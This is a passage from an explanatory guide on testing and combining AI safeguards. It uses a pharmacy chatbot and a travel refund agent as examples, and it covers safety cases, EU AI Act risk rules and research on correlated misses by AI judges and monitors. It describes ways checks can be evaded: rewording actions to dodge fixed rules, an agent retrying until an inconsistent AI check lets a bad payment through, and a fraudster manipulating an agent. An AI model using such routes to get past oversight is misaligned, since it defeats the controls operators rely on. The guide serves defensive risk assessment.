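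7. add other oversight wherever they relax a model's restrictions for those researchers

The first recommendation would have exposed the gap in BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues partly meet it by reporting results by theme and scoring harmless prompts separately. But they do not publicly name the weak theme, so a customer can't check whether its own product has the gap. This secrecy is reasonable, because naming the theme would also help attackers. Developers can request the benchmark and check for themselves, and a customer can ask whether its developer has done so.

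The third recommendation matters most to companies that rent a model, like the pharmacy, because the developer's own app may have different filters.

GovAI also sketches how to combine the results into overall "safeguard levels". These could help a regulator decide whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a given kind of attacker, but a single level could hide a weak category, as the supplier's 95.5% did. It would be sensible to set a minimum for each category of risk before combining the results.

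Customers may have to ask for such results. Almost all leading developers publish scores on capability benchmarks, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks as sparse.

### Why the whole product needs a test as well

The finished product needs testing even after each control has been tested against its own risk, because controls that pass separately can fail together. Suppose the pharmacy tests two of its controls separately. The chatbot asks 200 customers what else they take, and 190 of them name another medicine. The answer check then blocks all 200 unsafe pairs that the team picks from the medicines database. Both controls pass, but when customers write "those night-time flu sachets", the answer check finds nothing to compare because the database has no such entry. Only a test that runs from the customer's own words to the final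 answer would reveal this.

Users also experience the whole product rather than individual controls. In May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous requests in BioTIER, a benchmark from the research group SecureBio. By July it refused 73.5%, and Marshall and colleagues found that nearly all of the refusals now came from the service through which customers reach the model. SecureBio's plain-language summary, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, attributes the improvement to these refusals. A test of the model without that service would have missed the improvement.

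The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises testing controls both individually and in combination. Testing them individually helps engineers find the weak part, often earlier, and see what to fix. Testing them together shows more accurately how the product will behave in use and can reveal faults in how the parts interact, even when each works correctly on its own. The advice comes from companies that make the products being tested, but the reasoning is sound and agrees with lessons from other industries.

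The pharmacy can keep testing costs down by running many quick tests on each control and fewer, more realistic ones on the finished chatbot. It should still sort both sets of results by risk, because if the chatbot passes 98 of 100 mixed scenarios, the team needs to know which risks the two failures involved.

### The UK AI Security Institute's five steps

The British government's AI Security Institute evaluates developers' safeguards against misuse. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The table applies them to one of the pharmacy's smaller risks, a teenager asking how much cough syrup produces a high.

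| Step | What it involves | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Say what the safeguards must prevent, by whom, and on what assumptions | A teenager with no special skills must not get a recreational dose from the chatbot |
| Describe the safeguards | List those that act within the system, those that limit access to it, and those that keep the others effective | A filter on answers, account suspensions, and a monthly update of slang terms |
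| Gather evidence | Test the safeguards singly or together, ideally with outsiders who run the tests or review them | The team tests the filter, and a hired tester tries the finished chatbot |
| Plan further assessments | Decide how often to repeat the tests | Every three months and after each change of model |
| Decide whether this is enough | Write a justification and let others criticise it | The chief pharmacist signs it, and an addiction specialist reviews it |

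The usefulness of the third step depends largely on the first. When the requirement names the person and the outcome, a test of the whole chatbot gives evidence about that risk. The test can easily produce another average if the requirement is only that the chatbot "must be safe".

The steps don't specify how effective a safeguard has to be. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that developers need a measure of effectiveness and a threshold for it before they can use test results to decide whether to release a model.

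### From test results to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could test its safeguards against a specific risk. The example concerns a "novice" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who wants to use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how much time each member needs.

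The developer tests account bans separately because constant bans would interrupt the red team's work. In the main test, the developer tells red team members when they would have lost an account but does not ban them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the main result.

The next stage estimates how much this delay reduces harm. If *a* people a year make an attempt, each success causes damage *D*, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, then

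> risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant, for the assistant without safeguards and for the assistant with them. The safeguards change only *p*(*t*). A person who would have needed *r* answers, at a rate of *Q* per week, now also needs *E*(*r*) weeks to get past the safeguards:

> *p*<sub>with</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>without</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

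Suppose 100 people a year attempt a fraud that causes $1 million of damage when it succeeds. Half of them give up after 10 weeks and half after 30.

| Situation | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 30 weeks | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | $2.5 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 20% | $12.5 million |
| Safeguards triple the time needed | 1% | 5% | $3 million |
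| Safeguards double the time needed | 2% | 8% | $5 million |

If the safeguards triple the time, 30 weeks of work achieve as much as 10 weeks would without them, so the chance of success is 5%. The assistant then adds $0.5 million of damage a year instead of $10 million. If the safeguards only double the time, it adds $2.5 million. A developer with a limit of $1 million would release the assistant in the first case but not in the second, so the decision depends on how well the red team's effort represents that of real criminals.

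Clymer and colleagues want red-team members who are more skilled than the novices, have at least the same resources and earn large sums for succeeding. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though developers can choose cautious values. One assumption is that time is the only thing the assistant changes. The approach also works poorly when a few answers could cause great harm, because the developer may have no time to react.

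Its main advantage is that the assumptions are visible, so a critic can dispute the number of attempts or how much time people will spend. It suits deliberate misuse, where an obstacle can make someone give up. The pharmacy's customer with flu isn't trying to get past the control, so the useful measure for her risk is how often the control prevents a wrong answer.

### Testing with and without the control

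To measure how often a control prevents harm, a team has to run the same cases with the control on and off. A filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests adds little if the model would have refused nearly all of them anyway. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) made this comparison for monitors that look for signs of harm in a model's internal activity. It set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, and the monitors worked no better than the refusals.

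Public benchmarks occasionally allow a rough comparison of a model with and without a control. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* graded two Mistral models from late 2024 "Fair" on their own and "Good" with a filter on their answers. The filter evidently helped overall, but these grades don't show whether it helped with a specific risk such as self-harm.

The measurements should include harm as well as detection. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that act in the physical world, uses a set of measures that would suit many other products:

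- the share of unsafe instructions that get past the control
- the share that end in a hazardous action, which is usually lower because the agent may fail to carry them out
- the share of safe instructions that the control wrongly blocks
- the share of safe tasks that the agent completes, compared with the same agent without the control
- the delay the control adds

For example, a filter may block 80 of 100 unsafe instructions, and the agent may carry out five of the 20 that get through. If the agent would have carried out 25 without the filter, the filter prevented 20 hazardous actions. Using the 80 blocked instructions as the measure would overstate its benefit.

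SecureBio applies the same principle when it assesses models before release. It tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It also requests a version without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do for someone who got around them.

Test conditions should match the risk. For deliberate misuse, the Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers give their testers at least the resources they expect attackers to have, to keep the estimate conservative. A draft benchmark from MLCommons measures how far a system's safety falls when users attack it. Skilled attackers are the wrong testers for accidents. The pharmacy needs test questions in customers' own words, with brand names, spelling mistakes and missing details, and some should come late in a long chat, where safeguards tend to be weaker. BioTIER covers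 none of these conditions, since Marshall and colleagues tested single questions in one language, without attacks.

Suppose the pharmacy collects 200 questions about unsafe combinations and puts each one to the chatbot with and without the answer check.

| Questions | Approved without the check | Approved with the check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (150) | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Spanish (50) | 10 | 5 | 50% |
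| All (200) | 30 | 6 | 80% |

The pharmacy also asks about 200 safe combinations. The chatbot wrongly withholds an answer in four cases without the check and in 14 with it. The check prevents 24 wrong approvals in the first set but makes the chatbot withhold ten more useful answers in the second. However, unsafe combinations are probably much rarer in real chats than in this test.

With the check in place, the chatbot still approves one in ten of the unsafe combinations a Spanish-speaking customer might ask about, so the 80% would be the wrong figure to give her. Fifty questions are too few for a precise estimate, so the pharmacy should test more. In the meantime, it should send Spanish questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist.

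These tests end with the chatbot's answer, but the harm depends on what the customer does next. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes attacks on safeguards from controlled studies of what people achieve with a system. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial of the second kind, in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work. Access to mid-2025 language models produced no statistically significant improvement overall, although it seemed to help with some steps. Many participants in both groups failed to finish, which made a difference hard to detect, and today's models are far more capable. The trial still shows why a model's knowledge is a poor measure of what its users can do.

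The pharmacy could run a much smaller study. It could give volunteers an invented illness and two medicine packets, let them use the chatbot, and ask which tablets they would take and when. If the chatbot correctly warns against the combination but a quarter of the volunteers would take both anyway, the answer check worked, and the pharmacy needs to improve the warning's wording.

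## Combining controls and judging the risk that remains

Tests like these measure one control against one risk. A real deployment has several of each, so before launch somebody has to combine the results and decide whether the remaining risk is small enough.

### One agent, three risks

Suppose a travel company uses an AI customer service agent that answers refund questions, looks up bookings and sends refund payments. Without controls, the company expects the agent to give 1,000 wrong refund answers, disclose another customer's data 100 times and send 10 unauthorised payments a year.

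It plans three controls. A program checks each answer against the refund policy. Access limits let the agent open only the bookings of the customer it is talking to. A separate AI model has to approve each payment.

| Yearly events | Without controls | Answer check | Access limits | Payment approval | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund answers | 1,000 | Stops 80% | No effect | No effect | 200 |
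| Disclosures of another customer's data | 100 | No effect | Stops 95% | No effect | 5 |
| Unauthorised payments | 10 | No effect | No effect | Stops 90% | 1 |

The "no effect" entries matter as much as the percentages, because they keep readers from counting the access limits as protection against a bad payment. Each one needs a reason or a test to support it, and leaving the cell empty instead would leave it unclear whether anyone had checked.

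Together, the controls cut the number of events by 81%, from 1,110 to 206. That figure mostly reflects wrong refund answers, which are the most common and least harmful event. The risk assessment changes once the company estimates the average damage from each kind of event.

| Yearly events | Remaining | Average damage | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund answers | 200 | €20 | €4,000 |
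| Disclosures of another customer's data | 5 | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| Unauthorised payments | 1 | €20,000 | €20,000 |

The one unauthorised payment makes up 0.5% of the remaining events but 69% of the remaining damage. Without payment approval, events would rise only from 206 to 215, but expected damage would rise from €29,000 to €209,000. Improving the answer check to stop 90% of wrong answers would prevent another 100 events but save only €2,000.

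Even the average damage can mislead when one payment accounts for most of the total. Suppose nine of the ten unauthorised payments are for €1,000 and one is for €191,000. If the approval model catches the nine small ones and misses the large one, it stops 90% of the payments but prevents less than 5% of the damage. The company should therefore test the approval model on large payments separately.

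### When two checks miss the same cases

Because payments cause most of the remaining damage, the company adds a second payment check that also stops 90% of unauthorised payments. The number that gets past both checks is

> 10 × P(approval model misses) × P(second check misses, given that the approval model missed).

If the checks fail independently, the last term is 10%, and 0.1 payments a year remain, or one every ten years. If they miss the same payments, the last term is 100%, so one payment a year still remains and the second check adds nothing. Testing each check alone can't distinguish these cases, because both checks score 90% either way.

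If unauthorised payments average one a year, the company has about a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. If they average 0.1 a year, the chance is about 10%.

Two checks might fail together for several reasons. Both may rely on the same booking record, so a fraudster who alters the record gets past both. The approval model may stop the obvious cases and leave the second check with the hard ones, on which it does worse than 90%. If a member of staff does the second check and can see that the approval model has passed a payment, she may look at it less carefully.

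The usual argument for adding controls anyway is *defence in depth*, which means using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others still work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the one before. It also compares the approach to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially although none is fully effective. For AI, it suggests combining a safety-trained model with input and output filters and other monitors.

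Their definition calls for *independent* safeguards, and the argument depends on that independence. Vaccines and hand-washing work in different ways, so a virus that gets past one may well be stopped by the other. A safety-trained model and the filters around it may be much more alike, since developers often build filters from language models trained on similar text. Bengio and colleagues also think layers help mainly against accidents, malfunctions and deliberate misuse, and may do less about society-wide risks.

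Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it can matter whether safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten cases if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and tentatively concluded that many share the same weaknesses. The comparison is theoretical, so it identifies conditions under which several techniques might fail but doesn't measure how often they would.

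Dung and Mai conclude that a technique with unusual weaknesses can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. This also applies to the travel company, where a second check that stops 90% of unauthorised payments but misses the same ones as the approval model would leave one payment a year. An independent check that stops only half would leave an average of 0.5 a year.

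### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action failed to stop the same actions. One check used 174 fixed rules to search the action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were AI models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have stopped.

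| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of these judges missed a harmful action, the other missed it about half the time. When the judge paired with the fixed rules missed one, the rules missed it only about one time in eight. If the misses of the travel company's two payment checks overlapped as much as the two AI judges' did, about 0.5 unauthorised payments a year would remain, five times as many as with independent checks.

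Yang turns such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

> number of layers = ln(share that gets past all the checks) / ln(typical share that gets past one check)

The typical share is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. By this measure, the two judges count as 1.3 layers, and the rules plus a judge count as about 2.1. A figure slightly above two means the checks missed the same cases a little less often than chance would predict. Even four judges together counted as fewer than two layers. Choosing judges from different companies gave little or no reliable benefit.

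A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. An extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the fixed rules' misses by 20%, but the AI judges would have stopped every harmful action it newly caught anyway. The company should therefore judge a new check by the harmful actions it catches that currently get past all the existing checks.

Yang's results also depended on whether referring an action to a person counted as stopping it. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if it did and 9.8% if it didn't. The lower figure is right only if somebody reviews the referrals in time.

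These results are encouraging for combinations of rules and AI judges, but nobody in the test was trying to get past the checks. Someone familiar with the fixed rules could word a harmful action so that it triggers none of them. The rules also missed 53% of a set of actions they were not designed for. Yang detected no tendency for rules and judges to fail together, but had too little data to establish that they fail independently. It is also unclear how much of the overlap between AI judges comes from hard cases and how much from similar training.

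Other research points the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, the panel of *k* judges is worth

> *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could bring it above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Sentence pairs are not safety checks, though, and a panel decides by majority, while either of the travel company's checks can stop a payment alone. Kohli's result is a better warning against trusting agreement between models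 than an estimate of how many payments two of them would miss.

More capable models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found shared blind spots across 18 models from six families. It also linked stronger dependence between models to judges that approve too much.

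The problem extends to software that AI agents write. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions were written with different combinations of agent, model and programming language. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. A company that asks AI agents to write two separate payment checks can't assume that the checks will fail independently.

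Adding another layer of controls still usually helps, and it helps most when the new layer uses different information or works differently from the others. But multiplying the layers' miss rates is justified only when someone has tested the layers together.

Such a test needs many cases. If none of *n* unauthorised test payments gets past both checks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The company therefore needs about 300 test payments to support a claim that fewer than 1% get through. With 50, it could only claim that fewer than about 6% do. It takes less work to collect payments that the approval model is known to miss and see how many the second check catches.

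### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to manage risk throughout a system's life. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The travel company's agent is probably not high-risk, but the method is useful for any deployment.

According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and take measures aimed at the risks it has found. The remaining risk must then be acceptable both for each hazard and overall.

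The travel company could not meet such a requirement by reporting that it had prevented 81% of all events. It would have to justify the 200 wrong answers, the five disclosures and the one payment separately. Showing that each of the three is acceptable would not be enough, because small risks add up. If a system has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is about 18%.

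Article 9 also sets an order for choosing measures:

1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add controls for the risks that the provider can't eliminate.
3. Give the organisations that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

This closely follows the order in Guide 51, described earlier. Providers must also consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems interact. For example, the records that help a company trace errors can also expose people's private data, and human oversight under Article 14 may work poorly if the system produces more alerts than anyone can read. Providers must test against metrics and probability thresholds they set beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a favourable threshold after seeing the results.

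These duties don't apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Rule | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys | Not given here | 2 August 2028 |
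| Ban on AI undressing tools and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) | 2 December 2026 |

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to a listed system already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

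The ban on undressing tools covers AI systems that create or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick explains that it applies both to tools designed for this purpose and to systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. Whether a general image generator is legal can therefore depend on how well its controls prevent these images. Under such a rule, a company in xAI's position would have to show more than a fall in the number of images on its public account, because users could still make them through the app and website.

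### What counts as acceptable?

The AI Act doesn't define "acceptable", and legal scholars disagree about when a provider may stop reducing a risk. Suppose Article 9 did apply to the travel company and the second payment check costs €25,000 a year. If the check is independent of the approval model, it prevents 0.9 unauthorised payments, or €18,000 of damage.

| Reading of "acceptable" | When the provider may stop | Must it buy the second check? |
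|---|---|---|
| As far as possible | When no further reduction is possible | Yes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | When the next measure would cost grossly more than its benefit justifies | Probably, since it costs only 1.4 times its benefit |
| Cost-benefit | When the next measure would cost more than the harm it prevents | No |

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks as far as possible through design. The final text says "as far as technically feasible". Some scholars think this change leaves room for a cost-benefit test, which they also think fits the Act's aim of supporting innovation. However, the European Parliament proposed adding an explicit reasonableness standard to this provision, and the final text doesn't contain one.

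Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, favours "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard from safety engineering. He ties it to the state of the art, so acceptable risk shrinks as better methods become available. A provider might defend some remaining bias today on the grounds that nobody knows how to remove it, but that defence would fail once other providers had solved the problem.

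Teichmann's reading fits the wording somewhat better than a pure cost-benefit test, because a provider that stops as soon as costs exceed benefits will often leave a feasible design improvement undone. But "acceptable" is a broad word, and the courts haven't yet settled what it means. Whether a system's usefulness can justify a higher remaining risk is also disputed. If it can, a tool for diagnosing cancer might be allowed a level of risk that a tool for awarding staff bonuses would not. EU rules on medical devices expressly weigh risks against benefits, but Article 9 doesn't mention benefits.

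The second check is worth less if it misses many of the same payments as the first. If the two overlap as much as Yang's AI judges, the second prevents only about €10,000 of damage and costs 2.5 times that. If they miss exactly the same payments, it prevents nothing. The company has no good reason to buy it under any of these assumptions.

Some industries have firmer limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most capable AI models mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon. These thresholds are easier to test, but they don't account for how likely the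 harm is in a particular setting.

Developers also compare a new model's risk with that of existing models or other technology. The difference, called *marginal risk*, can be a reasonable guide to a single release, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that the baseline can rise with successive releases. If ten successive models each add 5% to the risk of the one before, the risk ends up 63% higher. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for checking developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release.

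### Why unlike risks are hard to add up

Article 9 requires a judgement on the overall risk, but it gives no method for adding a lost payment to a loss of privacy. The travel company added them by assigning a monetary value to each, so its conclusion depends on the values it chose. Unauthorised payments are the larger problem if each disclosure is valued at €1,000, but above €4,000 the five remaining disclosures do more damage than the one remaining payment.

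Calculating the cost at which the answer changes is often more useful than defending a single estimate. The company then only has to decide whether a disclosure costs more or less than €4,000. A leaked meal preference costs far less, but any sensible estimate would be higher if the agent told a violent former husband which hotel a customer was staying in. The two events therefore need separate entries in the risk register.

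A single total also hides who is harmed. The company probably loses the money from an unauthorised payment, while customers are harmed by a disclosure of their data. If managers add the two harms together, they may spend the budget on protecting the company's money and give little weight to customers' privacy.

Some harms don't suit this kind of trade. Teichmann notes that the AI Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or intrusion into privacy. He argues that systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable because it conflicts with a legal right. A provider couldn't make up for it by preventing more payment errors. Ziosi and colleagues describe cost-benefit analysis as a poor fit for safety decisions that involve great uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify.

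Adding the rows can also hide a common cause. A person who takes control of the travel company's agent might read other customers' bookings and send himself a refund in the same hour. The expected number of each event could still be correct, but the harm on the worst day would be much greater than either row suggests.

It is therefore better to set a limit for each serious risk first, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for exceeding it, as they can when test scores are averaged. The company can then compare the costs and benefits of the options that stay within every limit, using several plausible sets of prices. If the same option is best under all of them, the disagreement over prices doesn't affect the choice. If not, someone with responsibility for the decision has to choose and record the reason.

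### Safety cases

Developers can set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers in aviation, medical devices and defence software must produce one, which puts the burden of proof on them. Some AI developers now refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

The argument starts with a main claim, such as "The agent is safe enough to handle refunds for our own customers, in English, during office hours." It then divides this into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can examine. The travel company's case might contain these:

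| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get no more than 200 wrong refund answers a year | A test of the answer check on real questions | The test used an old version of the refund policy |
| The agent discloses other customers' data no more than five times a year | Hired testers tried to open other people's bookings | The testers didn't try group bookings, which several customers share |
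| No more than 0.1 unauthorised payments a year get through | Each payment check stopped 90% in its own test | The checks miss the same payments |

The main advantage is that a critic can see which claims to challenge. The evidence for the payment claim is plainly inadequate, because two separate tests can't show how the checks work together. That gap would go unnoticed in a checklist of controls.

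The main objection to safety cases is that they can give false confidence. The developer usually writes the case, wants to launch the product and looks for evidence that it is safe. A long, neatly structured document can then make a weak assumption look like an established fact. Boeing's safety argument for the 737 MAX-8 failed because its evidence, though real, came from a different aircraft.

A precise estimate can make this worse if it leaves out the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that the two payment checks are independent, and thinks that otherwise they miss the same payments. The expected number of unauthorised payments is then

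> 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 a year,

almost three times the figure in the safety case. Most of that risk comes from doubt about the argument. Testing the checks together would reduce the doubt, while a more precise measurement of each check's 90% would barely help.

The objection is a good reason not to accept a safety case on its developer's word, but without one, the decision often has no written reasoning behind it. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says that reviewers need the expertise and resources to evaluate the case. It suggests reading the case alongside a *risk case*, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. For the travel company, those experts could be fraud investigators who try to find a payment that passes both checks.

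If they find one, the company could add a third check, or it could limit the agent to €200 per payment and €1,000 a day, with both limits set in the banking system, and have staff handle larger refunds. The limits would cap losses even when nobody recognises a payment as fraudulent. If the agent sent ten unauthorised payments a year and both checks missed all of them, the company would lose at most €2,000. Staff who handle the larger refunds will make mistakes too, so their approvals need a separate row in the table.

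## Reviewing the match when the system or its use changes

The travel company's safety case covers refunds for its own customers, in English, during office hours. Suppose that, a year after launch, the supplier has replaced the model, a product manager has let the agent change customers' email addresses, a fifth of the chats are in Spanish, and the staff who approve large refunds spend ten seconds on each. All the controls are still in place, but the company tested them before these changes.

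| What changes | How a control can lapse | Signs | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The answer check recognises "within 30 days" but not the new model's "by the end of next month" | The share of answers that the check blocks jumps or drops | Before the switch, or as soon as the company learns of it |
| Tools or permissions | The agent can do something that no control covers | The logs show tools or records that the agent never used before | Before anyone turns on the permission |
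| Users | The team tested the controls only in English | Shifts in language, length of chats, time of day or the share of visitors that are AI agents | When a count passes a limit set in advance, such as 5% of chats in a new language |
| Attention to the control | Staff approve refunds without reading them | Faster approvals, fewer refusals, alarms that nobody answers | When most approvals take less time than a proper check |

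Organisations can easily miss a change of model because the supplier often makes it. In its framework for AI agents, IMDA, Singapore's authority for media and communications technology, advises organisations to keep testing after launch in case the model drifts or its environment changes.

If the answer check starts to block fewer answers, the new model may be making fewer mistakes, or the check may no longer detect them. To find out, the company can run the same 200 saved questions through the old and new systems. Suppose the number of wrong answers that reach the customer rises from 6 to 14, because ten questions got worse and two got better. If the switch had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The company should therefore look for the cause before it goes ahead.

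A team's reasons for leaving out a control can become outdated in the same way. One developer interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* worried less about invented tool calls, partly because larger models had stopped producing them. That reason no longer applies if the company switches to a smaller model to save money. Reid and colleagues warn that some techniques for overseeing agents depend on properties of current models that may not last.

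A new permission can do harm in combination with existing ones. Before it pays a refund, the travel company emails the customer a link to confirm the request. If the company lets the agent change email addresses for customers' convenience, a fraudster could persuade it to substitute his own address and then receive the link. Adding a seventh tool to an agent with six creates six new pairs, so the team has to check the new tool against each of the old ones. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the May 2026 version of IMDA's framework recommends robust procedures for managing changes, because small modifications can have larger effects as systems grow more complex.

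IMDA also suggests expanding a deployment in stages, for example by starting with trained users, the most secure tools or lower-risk internal systems. If the company makes one change at a time, it can tell which change caused a problem.

Staff attention can fade without anyone deciding it should, so the company has to measure it. Baker McKenzie reports that the updated framework suggests monitoring how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A low refusal rate may only mean that the agent rarely errs, as with approvals of a coding agent's actions, but very short response times are harder to explain that way. If a proper check of a refund takes two minutes and most approvals take ten seconds, staff are approving most refunds without a proper check.

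The team has already recorded what must be true for each control to work, so a review can start by finding the conditions that involve whatever has changed. For a new model, the team would retest the answer check and the approval model, which may now make the same mistakes as the agent if both run on the same model. The bank's limit of €200 per payment works the same way whatever software sends the payment, so it needs no new test. A full review once a year would catch gradual changes that don't trigger a review.

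### When an assistant becomes an agent

An assistant produces text for a person to act on, while an agent takes the action itself. Suppose the travel company's first product only drafted refund decisions, and an employee typed each payment into the banking system. She would probably have noticed a €9,000 refund on a €90 booking, although nobody had listed her typing as a control. When the company lets the software send payments, it loses that check. The notice that answers may contain mistakes is still on the screen, but nobody reads it before the money is sent.

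Errors also add up over the steps of a task. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and nothing corrects the mistakes, a 20-step task has a 67% chance of being completed without error. Nineteen of the 35 IBM developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* raised inaccurate output as a risk that agents make worse.

The developers came from different product teams, and each had worked on the risks of an agent their team was building for users. They described five kinds of control.

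| Kind of control | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Limiting what makes the system an agent | Asking the user before a deletion, offering fewer and more specific tools, replacing free planning with a fixed workflow |
| Reducing errors and recovering from them | Stopping after too many steps, having a second model check the work, letting the agent retry |
| Securing data and tools | Giving the agent only the user's own permissions, masking personal information, barring risky combinations of tools |
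| Preventing misunderstandings with users | Showing sources and steps, turning vague requests into specific plans |
| Applying good practice from ordinary software and language models | Backups, monitoring, code review, careful choice of model |

The first kind often makes the product less useful. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries, which made the search more adaptable but less repeatable. The developer said the agent now runs in a predefined workflow. A review can also reasonably lead a team to take back some of the freedom it gave an agent.

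A control that works for one agent may not work for another. Some developers made every action reversible, but others had agents whose actions nobody could undo. One team couldn't prepare a backup for every tool its agent relied on. Masking personal details protects customers in many products, but a bank's customer may need to see a transaction number to complete a task. A team that copies a control from its old assistant or from another team's agent has to check again that the conditions the control depends on are met.

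Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many controls, including second models that check an agent's work, run on language models themselves and can produce different results for the same input. One developer said that such a check adds "another point of failure".

This worry doesn't make AI-based checks useless, since a check that misses one bad action in ten still stops the other nine. But inconsistency does more damage with an agent, because an agent can try again. Five of the developers had built agents that reflect on their work, retry or otherwise improve their own results. If a check misses a bad payment 10% of the time at random, and the agent proposes the same payment after each refusal, the chance that it gets through within five attempts is

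> 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%.

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so repeating an identical request gains nothing. An AI-based check may give a different result on a retry, so the travel company could have the software end the task after the first refusal and pass it to an employee. Checking and retrying can therefore weaken each other, even though they are controls from the same row of the table.

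One developer whose team relied on a disclaimer called it a poor solution and "just giving up". That is a fair judgement for an agent, because a customer who reads the disclaimer after the agent has cancelled her flight can't prevent the cancellation. A disclaimer on an assistant at least gives the reader a reason to check the answer before acting on it.

The interviews also suggest why reviews don't happen. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work that controls require, which continues after launch because the risks change. Nine had put off work on risks because of time pressure, especially when products or models changed faster than the team could evaluate new safeguards. Fifteen said they had limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their job. In one case, another team didn't treat a vulnerability in its tool as a priority. The company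 should therefore name a person who can delay a release until the review is done, and suppliers should have to tell that person about changes.

All 35 developers worked at one company and had experience with such risks, so developers elsewhere may well have fewer controls. They also described their own work, and the study did not measure whether the controls worked.

### Replit's coding agent, July 2025

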